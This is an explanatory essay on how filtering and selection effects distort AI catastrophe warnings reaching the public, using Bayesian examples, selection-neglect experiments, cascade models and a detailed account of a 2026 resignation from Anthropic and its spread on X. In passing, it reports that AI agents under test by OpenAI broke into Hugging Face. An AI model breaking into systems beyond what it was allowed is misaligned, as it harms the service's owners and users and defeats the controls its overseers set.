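# Selection effects in how AI catastrophe claims reach the public

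## Filtered evidence and why true reports can mislead

Most people who hear that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe hear it second-hand, from a news article, an open letter, an interview or a social media post. A "catastrophe claim" here means a claim that AI could cause human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Hardly any readers can check such a claim directly, so they rely on reports, which go through a good deal of filtering before reaching them.

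A reader opens a feed and finds a post by an engineer at a large AI company, who writes that, from what she has seen at work, the technology may well kill everyone. Suppose she really works there and believes what she wrote. How much more worried the post should make the reader still depends on how many other engineers might have posted, what they would have written, and why the reader saw this post and not another.

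A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the process that selects the cases someone sees is related to what those cases show. Filtered evidence is true information that reached the reader because it supports, or opposes, a particular conclusion. A filter is any step between an event or opinion and the reader that lets some reports through more readily than others. An amplifying filter passes alarming reports more readily than reassuring ones, and a suppressing filter holds alarming reports back. Neither term implies bad faith, since a lawyer who adds a standard confidentiality clause to a contract may suppress a warning without having thought about AI.

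Filtering can happen at four stages. Somebody produces a claim, somebody discloses it, others spread it, and the reader notices it.

At the production stage, a person has to form a view and bother to write it down, or a laboratory has to run a test. An engineer who thinks the danger is overblown has less reason to write about it than a frightened colleague does. Whoever holds a result can usually withhold it, so disclosure is a separate decision, often made by a different person. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026), a theoretical study of rival advocates, starts from the observation that a public record can mislead even when every item in it is true.

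In 1922 the journalist Walter Lippmann called a newspaper the result of "a whole series of selections", a phrase quoted by Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. *NewsComp* (2023) describes journalists as picking events, then facts from their sources, then words. They mostly leave out events that didn't happen. The economist Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, notes that one rarely reads the headline "No terror attack in Afghanistan today." The strength and direction of these selection effects are hard to measure, which Bourgeois, Rappaz and Aberer (2019), in *Selection Bias in News Coverage*, attribute partly to the lack of a complete record of events to compare with the coverage. Selection can also become stronger as evidence is retold. In the mathematical model of *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026), people pass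 evidence to their successors. As communication gets easier, they end up passing on only the most telling kind of signal, at least in the equilibria that the model singles out.

Readers then filter the claims again by what they notice. Two people with identical feeds may stop at different posts, and they will probably tell others about the ones that frightened them.

### Bayes' rule for a report that has passed a filter

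Bayes' rule gives the size of the correct adjustment. It is easiest to use with odds: a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. In that form the rule reads

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the reader's confidence in the claim unchanged.

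The difficulty is deciding what counts as the evidence. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a blog post by a writer on rationality and AI risk, illustrates the problem with a "clever arguer", a salesman who wants to sell you a closed box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to say anything false, but he need not say everything he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds bear more often than empty ones, and then lists other signs, all of them genuine. If you update on each sign as though you had come across it yourself, a salesman with enough signs to choose from can make you believe anything.

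Yudkowsky then gives a simpler example, a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. He says the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything. The same true report supports different probabilities depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. If the speaker had decided in advance to report flips 4, 6 and 9 whatever they showed, three heads give a likelihood ratio of 8 and a probability of 89%. If the speaker reports every head and leaves out the tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability falls to 6%. If the speaker looks for any three heads to mention and ignores the rest, you have learned only that there were at least three, and the probability is 59%.

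So the evidence to put into Bayes' rule is the fact that this speaker, with whatever habits he has, told you this. The reader of the post needs the likelihood ratio for "this report reached me", not the one for "this report is accurate". Each of the four stages contributes a factor to that ratio. The first is how much more likely somebody is to produce such a report if the danger is real, the second is how much more likely the report then is to come out, and so on down to the reader's own attention.

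*Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, gives a precise condition under which one may ignore how a report was selected. Being told that something is true is equivalent to learning that it is true only if the source was equally likely to make the statement in every situation where it holds. In an old puzzle they use as an example, two of three prisoners, *a*, *b* and *c*, will be executed. Prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer says *c*. If the jailer tosses a coin whenever he could truthfully name either man, *a*'s chance of dying is still two in three. But if the jailer avoids naming *c* whenever he can, then hearing *c* means he had no choice, so *b* will live and *a* is certain to die. Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition holds rather rarely. They also concede that one often doesn't know the source's habits well enough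 to do the full calculation. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes cautious substitute rules for such cases.

Selective reporting of true results can mislead people even when nobody intends it to. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) models a propagandist who misleads policy makers without fraud, by biasing the total body of results they see. It notes that journalists can have the same effect without ill intent when they share only the most striking or novel studies. The blog post *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) demonstrates the technique on its readers by telling many stories about heart doctors who performed hundreds of needless operations for money. These stories prove little about cardiologists in general because the profession is large, and in any group of a million people where one in a thousand is a crook, a writer can find a thousand true stories of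 wrongdoing.

### Twenty insiders

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Before seeing the post, the reader puts the probability that the danger is real at 10%. Twenty insiders can see the relevant evidence. If the danger is real, each would warn the public with probability 0.6. If it isn't, each would still warn with probability 0.2, since people make mistakes and some are gloomy by temperament. For now, we assume they decide independently.

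Suppose the reader picks one of the 20 at random and asks her, and she warns. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9, and the probability rises from 10% to 25%.

Now suppose that the reader learns only that at least one of the 20 has warned. If the danger is real, this was almost certain to happen. If it is not, the probability was 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 0.99. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 1.01, so the reader should stay at roughly 10%. Someone whose feed reliably shows them any warning from any insider is in this position, even though it feels to them like meeting one engineer and hearing her warning.

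It would help to know how many of the 20 insiders warned. If *k* of them did and the rest did not, the ratio is 3ᵏ / 2²⁰⁻ᵏ.

| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One insider, picked at random, warns | 3 | 25% |
| At least one of 20 warned | 1.01 | 10% |
| 12 of 20 warned | 2,076 | 99.6% |
| 8 of 20 warned | 1.6 | 15% |
| 7 of 20 warned | 0.27 | 3% |
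| 4 of 20 warned | 0.001 | 0.01% |

If a newspaper asked all 20 engineers at a company and seven were willing to say that AI might kill everyone, it could run an alarming front-page story. On these numbers, though, the seven answers would be evidence against the danger, because about twelve engineers should have said so if the danger were real.

How much a set of reports tells a reader depends on the denominator, the total number of people, tests or events from which the reports came. If four out of four insiders warn of a danger, the likelihood ratio is 81 and the probability of the danger is 90%. If four out of ten do, the probability is 12%, and if four out of 20 do, the danger is almost ruled out. A reader who knows only that four insiders have spoken can't tell which case applies.

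She also needs to know how freely the insiders speak. Suppose fear for their jobs silences two in three of those who would otherwise warn the public. The chance that an insider gives a public warning then drops to 0.2 if the danger is real and to about 0.07 if it is not. Four warnings from 20 insiders now give a likelihood ratio of about 6.9 and a 43% probability that the danger is real. If she overlooked the silencing, she would mistake frightened insiders for unworried ones and nearly rule out the danger on the same evidence.

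An amplifying filter has the opposite effect on the weight of a warning. In an industry where all insiders have the original habits and state their views publicly, a feed might show warnings ten times as readily as reassurances. A reader who sees one statement from that feed has a 94% chance of seeing a warning if the danger is real and a 71% chance if it is not, so the ratio for a warning falls from 3 to 1.3. A reassurance from the same feed deserves extra weight, because its ratio is 0.22, compared with 0.5 without the filter.

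These calculations assume that the insiders judge independently, which colleagues seldom do. If the 20 work in five teams of four, and each team repeats whatever its most senior member thinks, then twelve warnings reflect the judgment of only three senior people out of five. The ratio falls from 2,076 to 6.75, and the reader ends at 43% instead of 99.6%. The four-warning case weakens too, because it reflects one senior person out of five, which gives a ratio of 0.19 and leaves the reader at 2%. Influence makes any count less informative in both directions. But it makes the bare news that somebody warned slightly more informative, with a ratio of about 1.5, because a false alarm is less likely among five independent judgments than among 20. Real colleagues fall somewhere between full independence and full copying. To estimate where, one would want to know who had read whose letter before signing,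 and who kept quiet because their colleagues did.

Yudkowsky cautions against ignoring every warning that has come through a filter, since "that argument was filtered" can be used to dismiss any argument one dislikes. The blue stamp is still evidence about the box. He argues that someone who knows a dispute well, and has already heard her own side's best points, has no reason to imagine that the other side is hiding more facts in her favour, and must face the facts in front of her. In his view, someone hearing only one side of a question for the first time should be much more careful. In a comment under the post, the economist Robin Hanson asked what the typical filters are in particular areas of life, and how much testimony is worth in each.

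Filters with opposite leanings can't be counted on to cancel out either. Cao and Sun give a small example in which one observation in five has the value 9 and the other four have the value 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate shows only 9s and his opponent shows only 4s. If they show equal numbers, the displayed average is 6.5, because the rare value appears as often as the common one, even though both sides told the truth and had the same space. The average comes out right if both sides start with the same number of slots and lose a slot for each item they withhold. The advocate of the 9s can then fill only a fifth of his slots while his opponent fills four fifths, and the displayed average is 5.

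### Do readers correct for the filter?

Enke tested this in an experiment at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. Participants estimated the average of the six and earned more money for accurate estimates. They saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. An automated information source then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side of their guess, adding others at random only if there were fewer than three. Someone who guessed high therefore saw every high number and few or none of the low ones. Participants knew how the source chose numbers and had to answer control questions about it before starting.

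Correcting for the missing numbers is easy. For a participant who guessed high, any missing number must be 50, 70 or 90, so she should count it as 70. The 74 people in the "Selected" group had to work this out themselves. A control group of 38 saw the same numbers, plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden one, so both groups had the same information.

In one of the eight tasks, participants first saw the number 150. The source then showed them 110, 150 and 110, and withheld a 50 and a 90. The four visible numbers average 130. Counting each missing number as 70 gives an estimate of 110, which happened to be the true value. The mean estimate was 109.8 in the control group and 119.4 in the Selected group. On a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (averaging only the visible numbers), being in the Selected group raised neglect by 0.4 to 0.6 across all the tasks, depending on the statistical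 method. The mistake also lowered expected earnings from the estimates, which were €6.33 in the Selected group and €10.32 in the control group.

This error is selection neglect, the habit of treating filtered evidence as a fair sample. Enke worked out the rule that best described each person's answers, pooling the Selected group with two variants of it. About 60% of participants either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or neglected them fully, so it is mostly wrong to infer from the average that everyone corrects about halfway. Among those who followed a stable rule, the figure was 87%, and very few consistently corrected in part. But only 53% of participants were consistent enough to count as having a stable rule. The rest wavered from task to task, with average neglect of about 0.35.

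Lack of skill only partly explains why people neglect the hidden numbers, since almost 80% answered correctly when the experimenters asked outright what a batch of high or low numbers would average. Many participants seem not to have thought of the hidden numbers. In another version, the experimenters added a one-line on-screen hint to also pay attention to the draws the source did not show, which cut mean neglect from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. Feedback on six earlier tasks made no difference. Harder arithmetic increased neglect, even when the missing numbers were no harder to work out. Enke expects the correction to be much more difficult outside the laboratory, which seems right because users are not told a feed's selection rule and then tested on it.

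Later experiments had similar results. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from the outcomes of others, though it was milder when the players' information was more alike. The experiment by Farina and colleagues is closest to the case of the reader and the post. A sender saw up to 50 pieces of evidence and could show only one or three of them to a receiver. The sender wanted the receiver to guess high, and most senders showed their best pieces. Receivers grew more sceptical as the pool of evidence got larger, so they understood the problem in general terms, but their guesses were still too high in every version of the game. They were also too trusting when senders held evidence back. The experimenters had told all the receivers the size of the pool. Farina and colleagues note that outside the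 laboratory, the sender may know that number while the receiver does not.

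## Resignation warnings from AI laboratories, 2023 to 2026

For several years, real insiders have published warnings like the imaginary engineer's. On 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Five days later the post had 169 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts his resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading laboratories since 2023. Three of the people who left earlier were more senior than Coxon, but none of them had an effect like his.

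| Who left, and when | Position | The warning | How it came out | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Pioneer of neural networks, at Google | General AI could be much nearer than he had thought | Newspaper interview | Not a post on X |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Joint head of a safety team at OpenAI | Safety had come second to new products | Posts on X | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Head of a safeguards research team at Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | Resignation letter, posted on X | About 1 million |
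| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Researcher on model training at Anthropic, before that at OpenAI | Builders of AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | Newspaper exclusive and seven posts on X | About 169 million |

Hinton left Google to speak freely, and told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought general AI was decades away. He has also put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) presents this estimate alongside similar ones from Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Reporters now mention Hinton's Nobel Prize, which he won in 2024, after he had left Google.

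Leike's post is less similar to Coxon's than Lichtenberg's phrase "nearly identical" suggests. The line that made Leike's post famous is a complaint about a company's priorities. Sharma's best-known sentence gives no date and does not mention AI. Coxon named an outcome and a deadline, and he attributed the belief to the people doing the work. The four warnings raise similar concerns, but Coxon's is the easiest to repeat to someone who has never thought about the subject.

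The audiences also differed. When Hinton spoke, ChatGPT was five months old and people were mostly astonished by it. Leike left OpenAI six months after its board had fired and reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Lichtenberg thinks much of the public saw this as an internal company story. Sharma resigned the month several pollsters saw American opinion begin to turn against data centres. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them quickly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had also broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

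Reach is how often a claim was displayed or viewed, so one person who scrolls past a post several times can add several views. In the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) wrote that Coxon's posts reached "more than 100 million people overnight", apparently treating views as people. The number of people must be smaller, and the number who read all seven posts must be smaller still.

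### The week of 8 September

The story first appeared in an exclusive *Wall Street Journal* interview, in which Coxon explained that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. According to a Greek summary, Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he had found Anthropic's safety work sincere but had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down. He thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

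Coxon then posted a thread on X, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* appears to reproduce in full in Turkish. After announcing his resignation, he warned that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power. In the third post, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He then explained why they keep building it. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, have not taken in what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. He called this an arrogant gamble for a private company. He was hopeful about coordination between American laboratories, though he thought a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities might be necessary. He ended by asking other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions.

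Several people at the laboratories backed Coxon almost at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence that was clearly on track. His reply was among those that began arriving within minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026). Stanciuc's article about it, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), was online by 07:33 UTC the next morning.

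Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, posted in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, also quotes him as saying that the more senior employees are more concerned. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

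By Wednesday the first post had passed 110 million views, and by Friday 150 million. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years trying to get this message across, wished a "Happy Coxon Day" to anyone who would one day celebrate it. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, but the blogger paddo (2026) notes in *I Agree With Jacob* that Sanders had started on it before the thread.

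Evidence from outside X suggests that people paid attention. According to a *Journal* report in the Hindustan Times, page views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, to a record. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on a book predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone, said his publisher had told him that the book sold more copies that Wednesday than it usually sells in a week. Palisade, a small research organisation, received several private donations in two days, including one of $40,000. Soares and Palisade both benefit from the attention and supplied this information themselves, so the Wikipedia count is the strongest of these measures. It shows that people looked for information, but not what they concluded.

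Amodei responded on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress in AI capabilities. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo compared Amodei's and Coxon's texts and found that they agree only on the diagnosis. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, whereas Coxon was willing to consider a temporary ban. According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Amodei said he had become more worried because of the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of AI that improves itself without human help, and did not cite Coxon's resignation as a reason.

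### Who helped him, and how long he was there

Coxon's critics soon claimed that somebody had organised the whole thing. The evidence is much better for some parts of this claim than for others.

In a *Journal* profile, which ran in the Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon said he had decided to leave on his own and had then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. He had also told the *Journal* that he consulted others who had left AI companies for similar reasons. According to the profile, the friends and community members, including researchers at nonprofits that have long warned of catastrophe, quickly amplified his statements. Part of the early amplification therefore came from people who knew him or shared his cause.

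According to a timeline that sceptics compiled and paddo reports, the *Journal* article appeared 18 minutes before the thread, and three AI policy accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes. He reads this as an ordinary press embargo, where a newspaper gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time. The exclusive itself shows that Coxon spoke to a reporter before he posted. The *Journal* also describes a viewer in Detroit who watched him on CNN that Tuesday. If the day is right, someone probably arranged the interview before anyone could know how widely the thread would spread.

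The more serious allegation comes from Pirate Wires, a technology and politics publication focused on Silicon Valley, whose report Asianet Newsable summarises. Two people familiar with the matter told Pirate Wires that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon on media appearances. Pirate Wires also reviewed an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. DEY.'s past clients include Yudkowsky and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon in an interview whether any outside parties had helped with the campaign, he answered "Not at all." The firm does not publicly list him as a client, and neither he nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires.

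Taken at face value, the email shows that a professional firm was seeking interviews for him the day after the post. It does not show who wrote the thread or whether the firm was involved before Tuesday. His answer on Fox is hard to reconcile with the report or with what he told the *Journal*, unless he took "campaign" to mean only the decision to resign and the text he wrote.

Whether Coxon answered Baier honestly matters especially for his claim in the thread that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reproduces the passage. Readers have mostly his word for those private conversations, and a misleading answer on television would be a reason to trust it less, though not a reason to doubt what Hubinger and Marks wrote under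 their own names.

Allies of the Trump administration and of the technology industry went further. They suggested that a network of nonprofits had worked with Coxon on his exit to win regulation that the nonprofits or the largest companies want. They cited past ties between research organisations and laboratory staff, but such ties are common in a small field and would exist whether or not anyone had planned his exit. paddo considers the funding claims thin, though he notes that nobody has answered them. Coxon told the *Journal* that nobody could manufacture a response of that size. He is probably right about the size, but people can plan a launch without being able to control how far it spreads.

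Coxon's length of service is also disputed. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, which is consistent with the company's six-month vesting requirement. paddo cites a Daily Caller report that he started in July, and says critics put his stay at six weeks. A July start would mean he stayed ten weeks at most, which is consistent with the critics' figure but not with Coxon's.

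The opening post also says that he spent "the last three years" on research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic". Almost all of that time was at OpenAI, which he joined in 2023, though a quick reader could assume he had long experience at both. His remarks about Anthropic's culture therefore rest on at most a few months there, which makes him a weaker witness on the company but has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He did not work on safety, and a former colleague described him to the *Journal* as a "normal researcher" with typical concerns.

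### Three kinds of cascade

One family of explanations for why this warning drew 169 million views is that people react to other people's reactions, so a small start can grow very large. Commentators on the Coxon episode have used the word "cascade" for several mechanisms, which have different implications for a reader.

In an information cascade, people sensibly copy others because they assume the others know something. Suppose people decide one after another whether a danger is real, and at the start both answers look equally likely. Each person has a private clue that points to the right answer two times in three. Each can see earlier decisions but not the clues behind them, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with her own clue.

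The first person follows her clue. If the second person's clue agrees, he decides the same way. Even if the third person's clue points the other way, it is one clue against two, so she should ignore it and join them. The fourth knows that the third would have joined whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her decision and joins as well. Everyone after them does the same. If the first two people disagree, their decisions cancel and the process starts again with the third.

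The first two clues are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, so one cascade in five ends with everybody agreeing on the wrong answer. Agreement among a thousand people gives a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as the first two alone, because the other 998 never used their own clues. Someone who treated their answers as independent judgments would be practically certain, when the correct probability is 80%.

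The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term "availability cascade" for a process in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, which leads them to repeat it. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so the process doesn't require them to reason about what others know. In Kuran and Sunstein's account, people also repeat a view to stay in good standing with others, and activists sometimes try to start a cascade. Lichtenberg, who applies the idea to Coxon, stresses that the original claim need not be false. A true warning can spread this way as readily as a false one, so the size of the cascade doesn't show whether the warning is true.

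A preference cascade starts with people who already hold a view but hide it. Kuran also studied this, in work on why revolutions come as a surprise. Ten colleagues might all privately fear the technology they are building. One will speak regardless, a second will speak once one person has, a third needs two to go first, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the second colleague needs two people to go first instead of one, the first speaks and nobody follows. An outsider would see unanimous alarm in the first case and a lone eccentric in the second, even though both groups hold the same beliefs. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example to explain riots.

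Of the three, only the preference cascade gives the public much new information, because each person who speaks up reveals a view she had already formed. In the other two, later speakers mostly repeat what earlier ones said.

### What the ranking on X adds

X's default feed ranks posts by how likely the user is to like, reply to or repost them. Smitha Milli and colleagues audited this system in early 2023, when the site was still called Twitter. They collected the posts the ranking picked for each participant and the newest posts from the accounts that person followed, then asked participants about both. The ranking favoured emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to political opponents. Participants said the political posts it picked made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer those posts to the ones in the chronological feed.

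The audit didn't cover warnings about AI, and X has had more than three years to change its ranking since. Still, the findings make it plausible that a frightening post accusing two famous companies of gambling with people's lives would do well there. But Leike and Sharma also posted on X, so a ranking system that treated all three posts alike could not by itself explain why one got 169 times as many views as another.

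What it can do is magnify small differences. Suppose 100,000 people see a post at first, and every view leads on average to *r* further views through reposts, replies and the feed. As long as *r* is below 1, the total is

total views = 100,000 / (1 − *r*)

In this invented example, the post ends at one million views if *r* is 0.9 and 100 million if *r* is 0.999, so an 11% difference in how readily it spreads produces a hundredfold difference in reach. Any process whose output feeds back into it behaves this way near the threshold. Almost anything could account for the 11%, such as a sharper sentence, a slow news day, or a well-known person's reply in the first hour.

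Sharma's letter had about 5,000 reposts for roughly one million views, or one for every 200. Coxon's first post had 164,000 for 169 million, or one for about every 1,030, so the people who saw it were only a fifth as likely to repost it. Some decline is normal, since a post's first viewers tend to be sympathetic followers and later ones are strangers, and Sharma's count covers only 48 hours. Still, the figures fit better with Coxon's extra views coming from repeated exposure to new people through the feed, the press and prominent replies than from viewers who were unusually keen to pass his message on.

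### Which explanation fits

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, and paddo agrees. He writes that earlier resignations met with silence from inside the company, but this time senior staff confirmed the warning within hours, which turned one man's claim into a disclosure. Hubinger replied early enough that his reply could have caused much of the warning's reach, and Axios judged that it made the warning "vastly more explosive". Many readers took the reply for a blunder or a calculated advertisement ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation, and they presumably shared it too.

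However, the belief was already public. Hinton, Musk and Amodei had all publicly given their estimates of the risk. In July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies (more than 1,300 according to Nolan) had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. The letter did not say that AI would kill everyone, but the employees signed it under their own names. Noahpinion makes the same point about surveys of AI researchers, many of whom have long given extinction a substantial probability.

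One of paddo's examples also gets the order of events wrong. He lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the insiders who answered Coxon with a call for "extreme caution". But Pachocki wrote those words in a blog post that the *Journal*'s exclusive had quoted before the thread appeared.

A preference cascade may still describe the replies from a handful of Anthropic staff, but an availability cascade is a more natural description of the reaction among millions of strangers, who had no secret view to reveal. A pastor in Miami told the *Journal* that one of his worship leaders had said it felt "next level because it's everywhere in the press now". This is almost exactly the mechanism Kuran and Sunstein describe, though a single quotation can't show how common the reaction was. Information cascades are harder to find here, because seeing a post is not a decision. They would show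 up in what people later endorsed, for example if legislators backed a ban mainly because other legislators had.

Lichtenberg favours the national mood as an explanation and combines it with the cascades, arguing that anger about data centres had prepared an audience and made a cascade easier to start. This fits the contrast between 2023 and 2026, but it fits the two cases in between less well. Sharma wrote nearly two years after Leike, just as opinion was turning, and got about a sixth as many views. Seniority doesn't predict reach either, since the least senior of the four had by far the greatest reach.

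Noahpinion says it does not know why Coxon's resignation post spread, but suggests three possible reasons: the Hugging Face attack, a mathematical breakthrough by an AI model, and a general sense that AI had become much more capable. OpenAI was briefing reporters on the breakthrough the day Coxon posted.

With four cases and at least six differences between them, nobody can isolate the cause of the wider reach of Coxon's warning. The evidence supports at most a combination of causes. Coxon had a blunter message than his predecessors, a newspaper's backing, friends ready to repost, an audience that was already uneasy, and a senior colleague who answered with a number. The feed then amplified whatever advantage these gave him, though only the colleague's answer has much to do with whether the warning is true.

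Reach is therefore poor evidence. The 169 million views would support the claim only if a post were noticeably more likely to spread that far when the danger is real than when it isn't. The truth about extinction was presumably much the same in February, when Sharma got one million views, as in September. The public evidence had changed by then, particularly with the Hugging Face attack, and a reader can reasonably become more worried because of that attack. But if the attack also helped the post spread, a reader who updates on both the attack and the view count is counting the attack twice.

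Wikipedia traffic and book sales don't show whether the public changed its mind. A better guide would be polls that asked comparable samples, before and after 8 September, how likely they thought a catastrophe was, rather than whether they had heard of one. Even a large shift in opinion would not measure the danger itself.

### What his sacrifice and his colleagues' agreement are worth

Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic, which was heading for a valuation of up to $2 trillion. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but his thread also attacked OpenAI, so those shares give him little reason to invent a warning. The usual charge that such warnings are disguised marketing is therefore weaker against him than against a serving executive.

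A sacrifice of this kind is evidence that the speaker is sincere, which strengthens her warning, but only up to a limit. The insiders in the earlier example warn with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. If they make up half the industry, and the other half are promoters who issue a warning half the time whether or not the danger is real, a warning from someone picked at random has a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.35, or about 1.6. It raises a reader's probability that the danger is real from 10% to 15%. If the speaker proves that she is not a promoter, the ratio returns to 3 and the reader's probability rises to 25%. Giving up ten times as much money could not raise it further, because she could still be honestly mistaken.

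Coxon's most quoted sentence is about what the builders of AI believe. The replies from Coxon's colleagues Hubinger and Marks are strong evidence for that claim, because both build AI and were describing themselves and the people around them. They replied while still employed, in the weeks before a stock market listing. Their replies are weaker evidence that AI really could kill everyone, because they are opinions, including Hubinger's personal estimate of 10%, from well-informed people who, by their own account, don't know how to control the systems in question.

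The colleagues who agree are also a selected group, because Anthropic attracts people who were already worried. Coxon had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, while still at school, and he chose Anthropic partly for its reputation on safety. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* calls the staff who exchange such probabilities a "very, very strange niche community" and expresses doubt that most of them know much about the fields in which they imagine the catastrophe beginning. If a company hires people who are already afraid, their fear is weaker evidence of what they have seen inside it.

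The employees who replied were also self-selected. Those who thought Coxon was wrong had reason to keep quiet, because it is unpleasant to contradict a man who has just given up his shares and has the sympathy of millions. Some of his supporters were also not independent of him. Benton appears to have been his teammate at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lichtenberg and paddo present Benton as an Anthropic researcher, but according to a profile in the Hindustan Times, he had left in late August for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. That leaves Hubinger and Marks as the named Anthropic employees who backed Coxon in public that week, out of a much larger staff.

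Gary Marcus's partial support for Coxon carries extra weight because he has spent years arguing that AI companies exaggerate what their systems can do. He found the thread a disconcerting and plausible first-hand view of how people in two leading laboratories think. He did not support the deadline, and wrote that Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do anytime soon. An executive coach, by contrast, told the *Journal* that none of the dozen or so chief executives he had spoken to at a Bay Area event took the threat to humanity seriously. These executives are also a selected group, and most of them probably know less about the newest models than Hubinger does.

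It would help most to know how many researchers left these companies over the same years without issuing a warning. Besides Hinton and Sharma, Noahpinion names Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Steve Adler, all formerly of OpenAI, as earlier examples. Leike and Coxon bring the total to seven. Suppose, for illustration, that a departing researcher issues a public warning with probability 10% if the danger is real and 3% if it is not, and that a reader starts at 10% as before. If 50 researchers left in all, seven warnings raise the probability of danger to 95%. If 100 left, they raise it to 32%. If 200 left, seven warnings are strong evidence against the danger and lower the probability to below 0.1%.

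The result depends almost as much on how freely people can speak when they leave. Some former employees have signed agreements not to criticise the company, and others have shares to lose. If such pressures silence half of those who would otherwise warn, the two probabilities drop to 5% and 1.5%, and seven warnings among 200 departures raise the reader's estimate back to about 32%. The calculation also treats the seven warnings as independent, but Coxon told the *Journal* that he took note when Kokotajlo and others left OpenAI, and that he consulted people who had quit for similar reasons before announcing his own departure. A proper count would therefore need to record who left, what they had signed, and whom they had talked to first.

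## Survey figures on what AI researchers think about extinction

The colleagues who backed Coxon in public chose to do so, and nobody counted those who read his thread and were unmoved. Survey organisers can fix the denominator in advance by listing the researchers they will question, then record how many never reply. This makes a survey harder to dismiss than a handful of resignations. One survey result often cited in the debate is that half of AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction.

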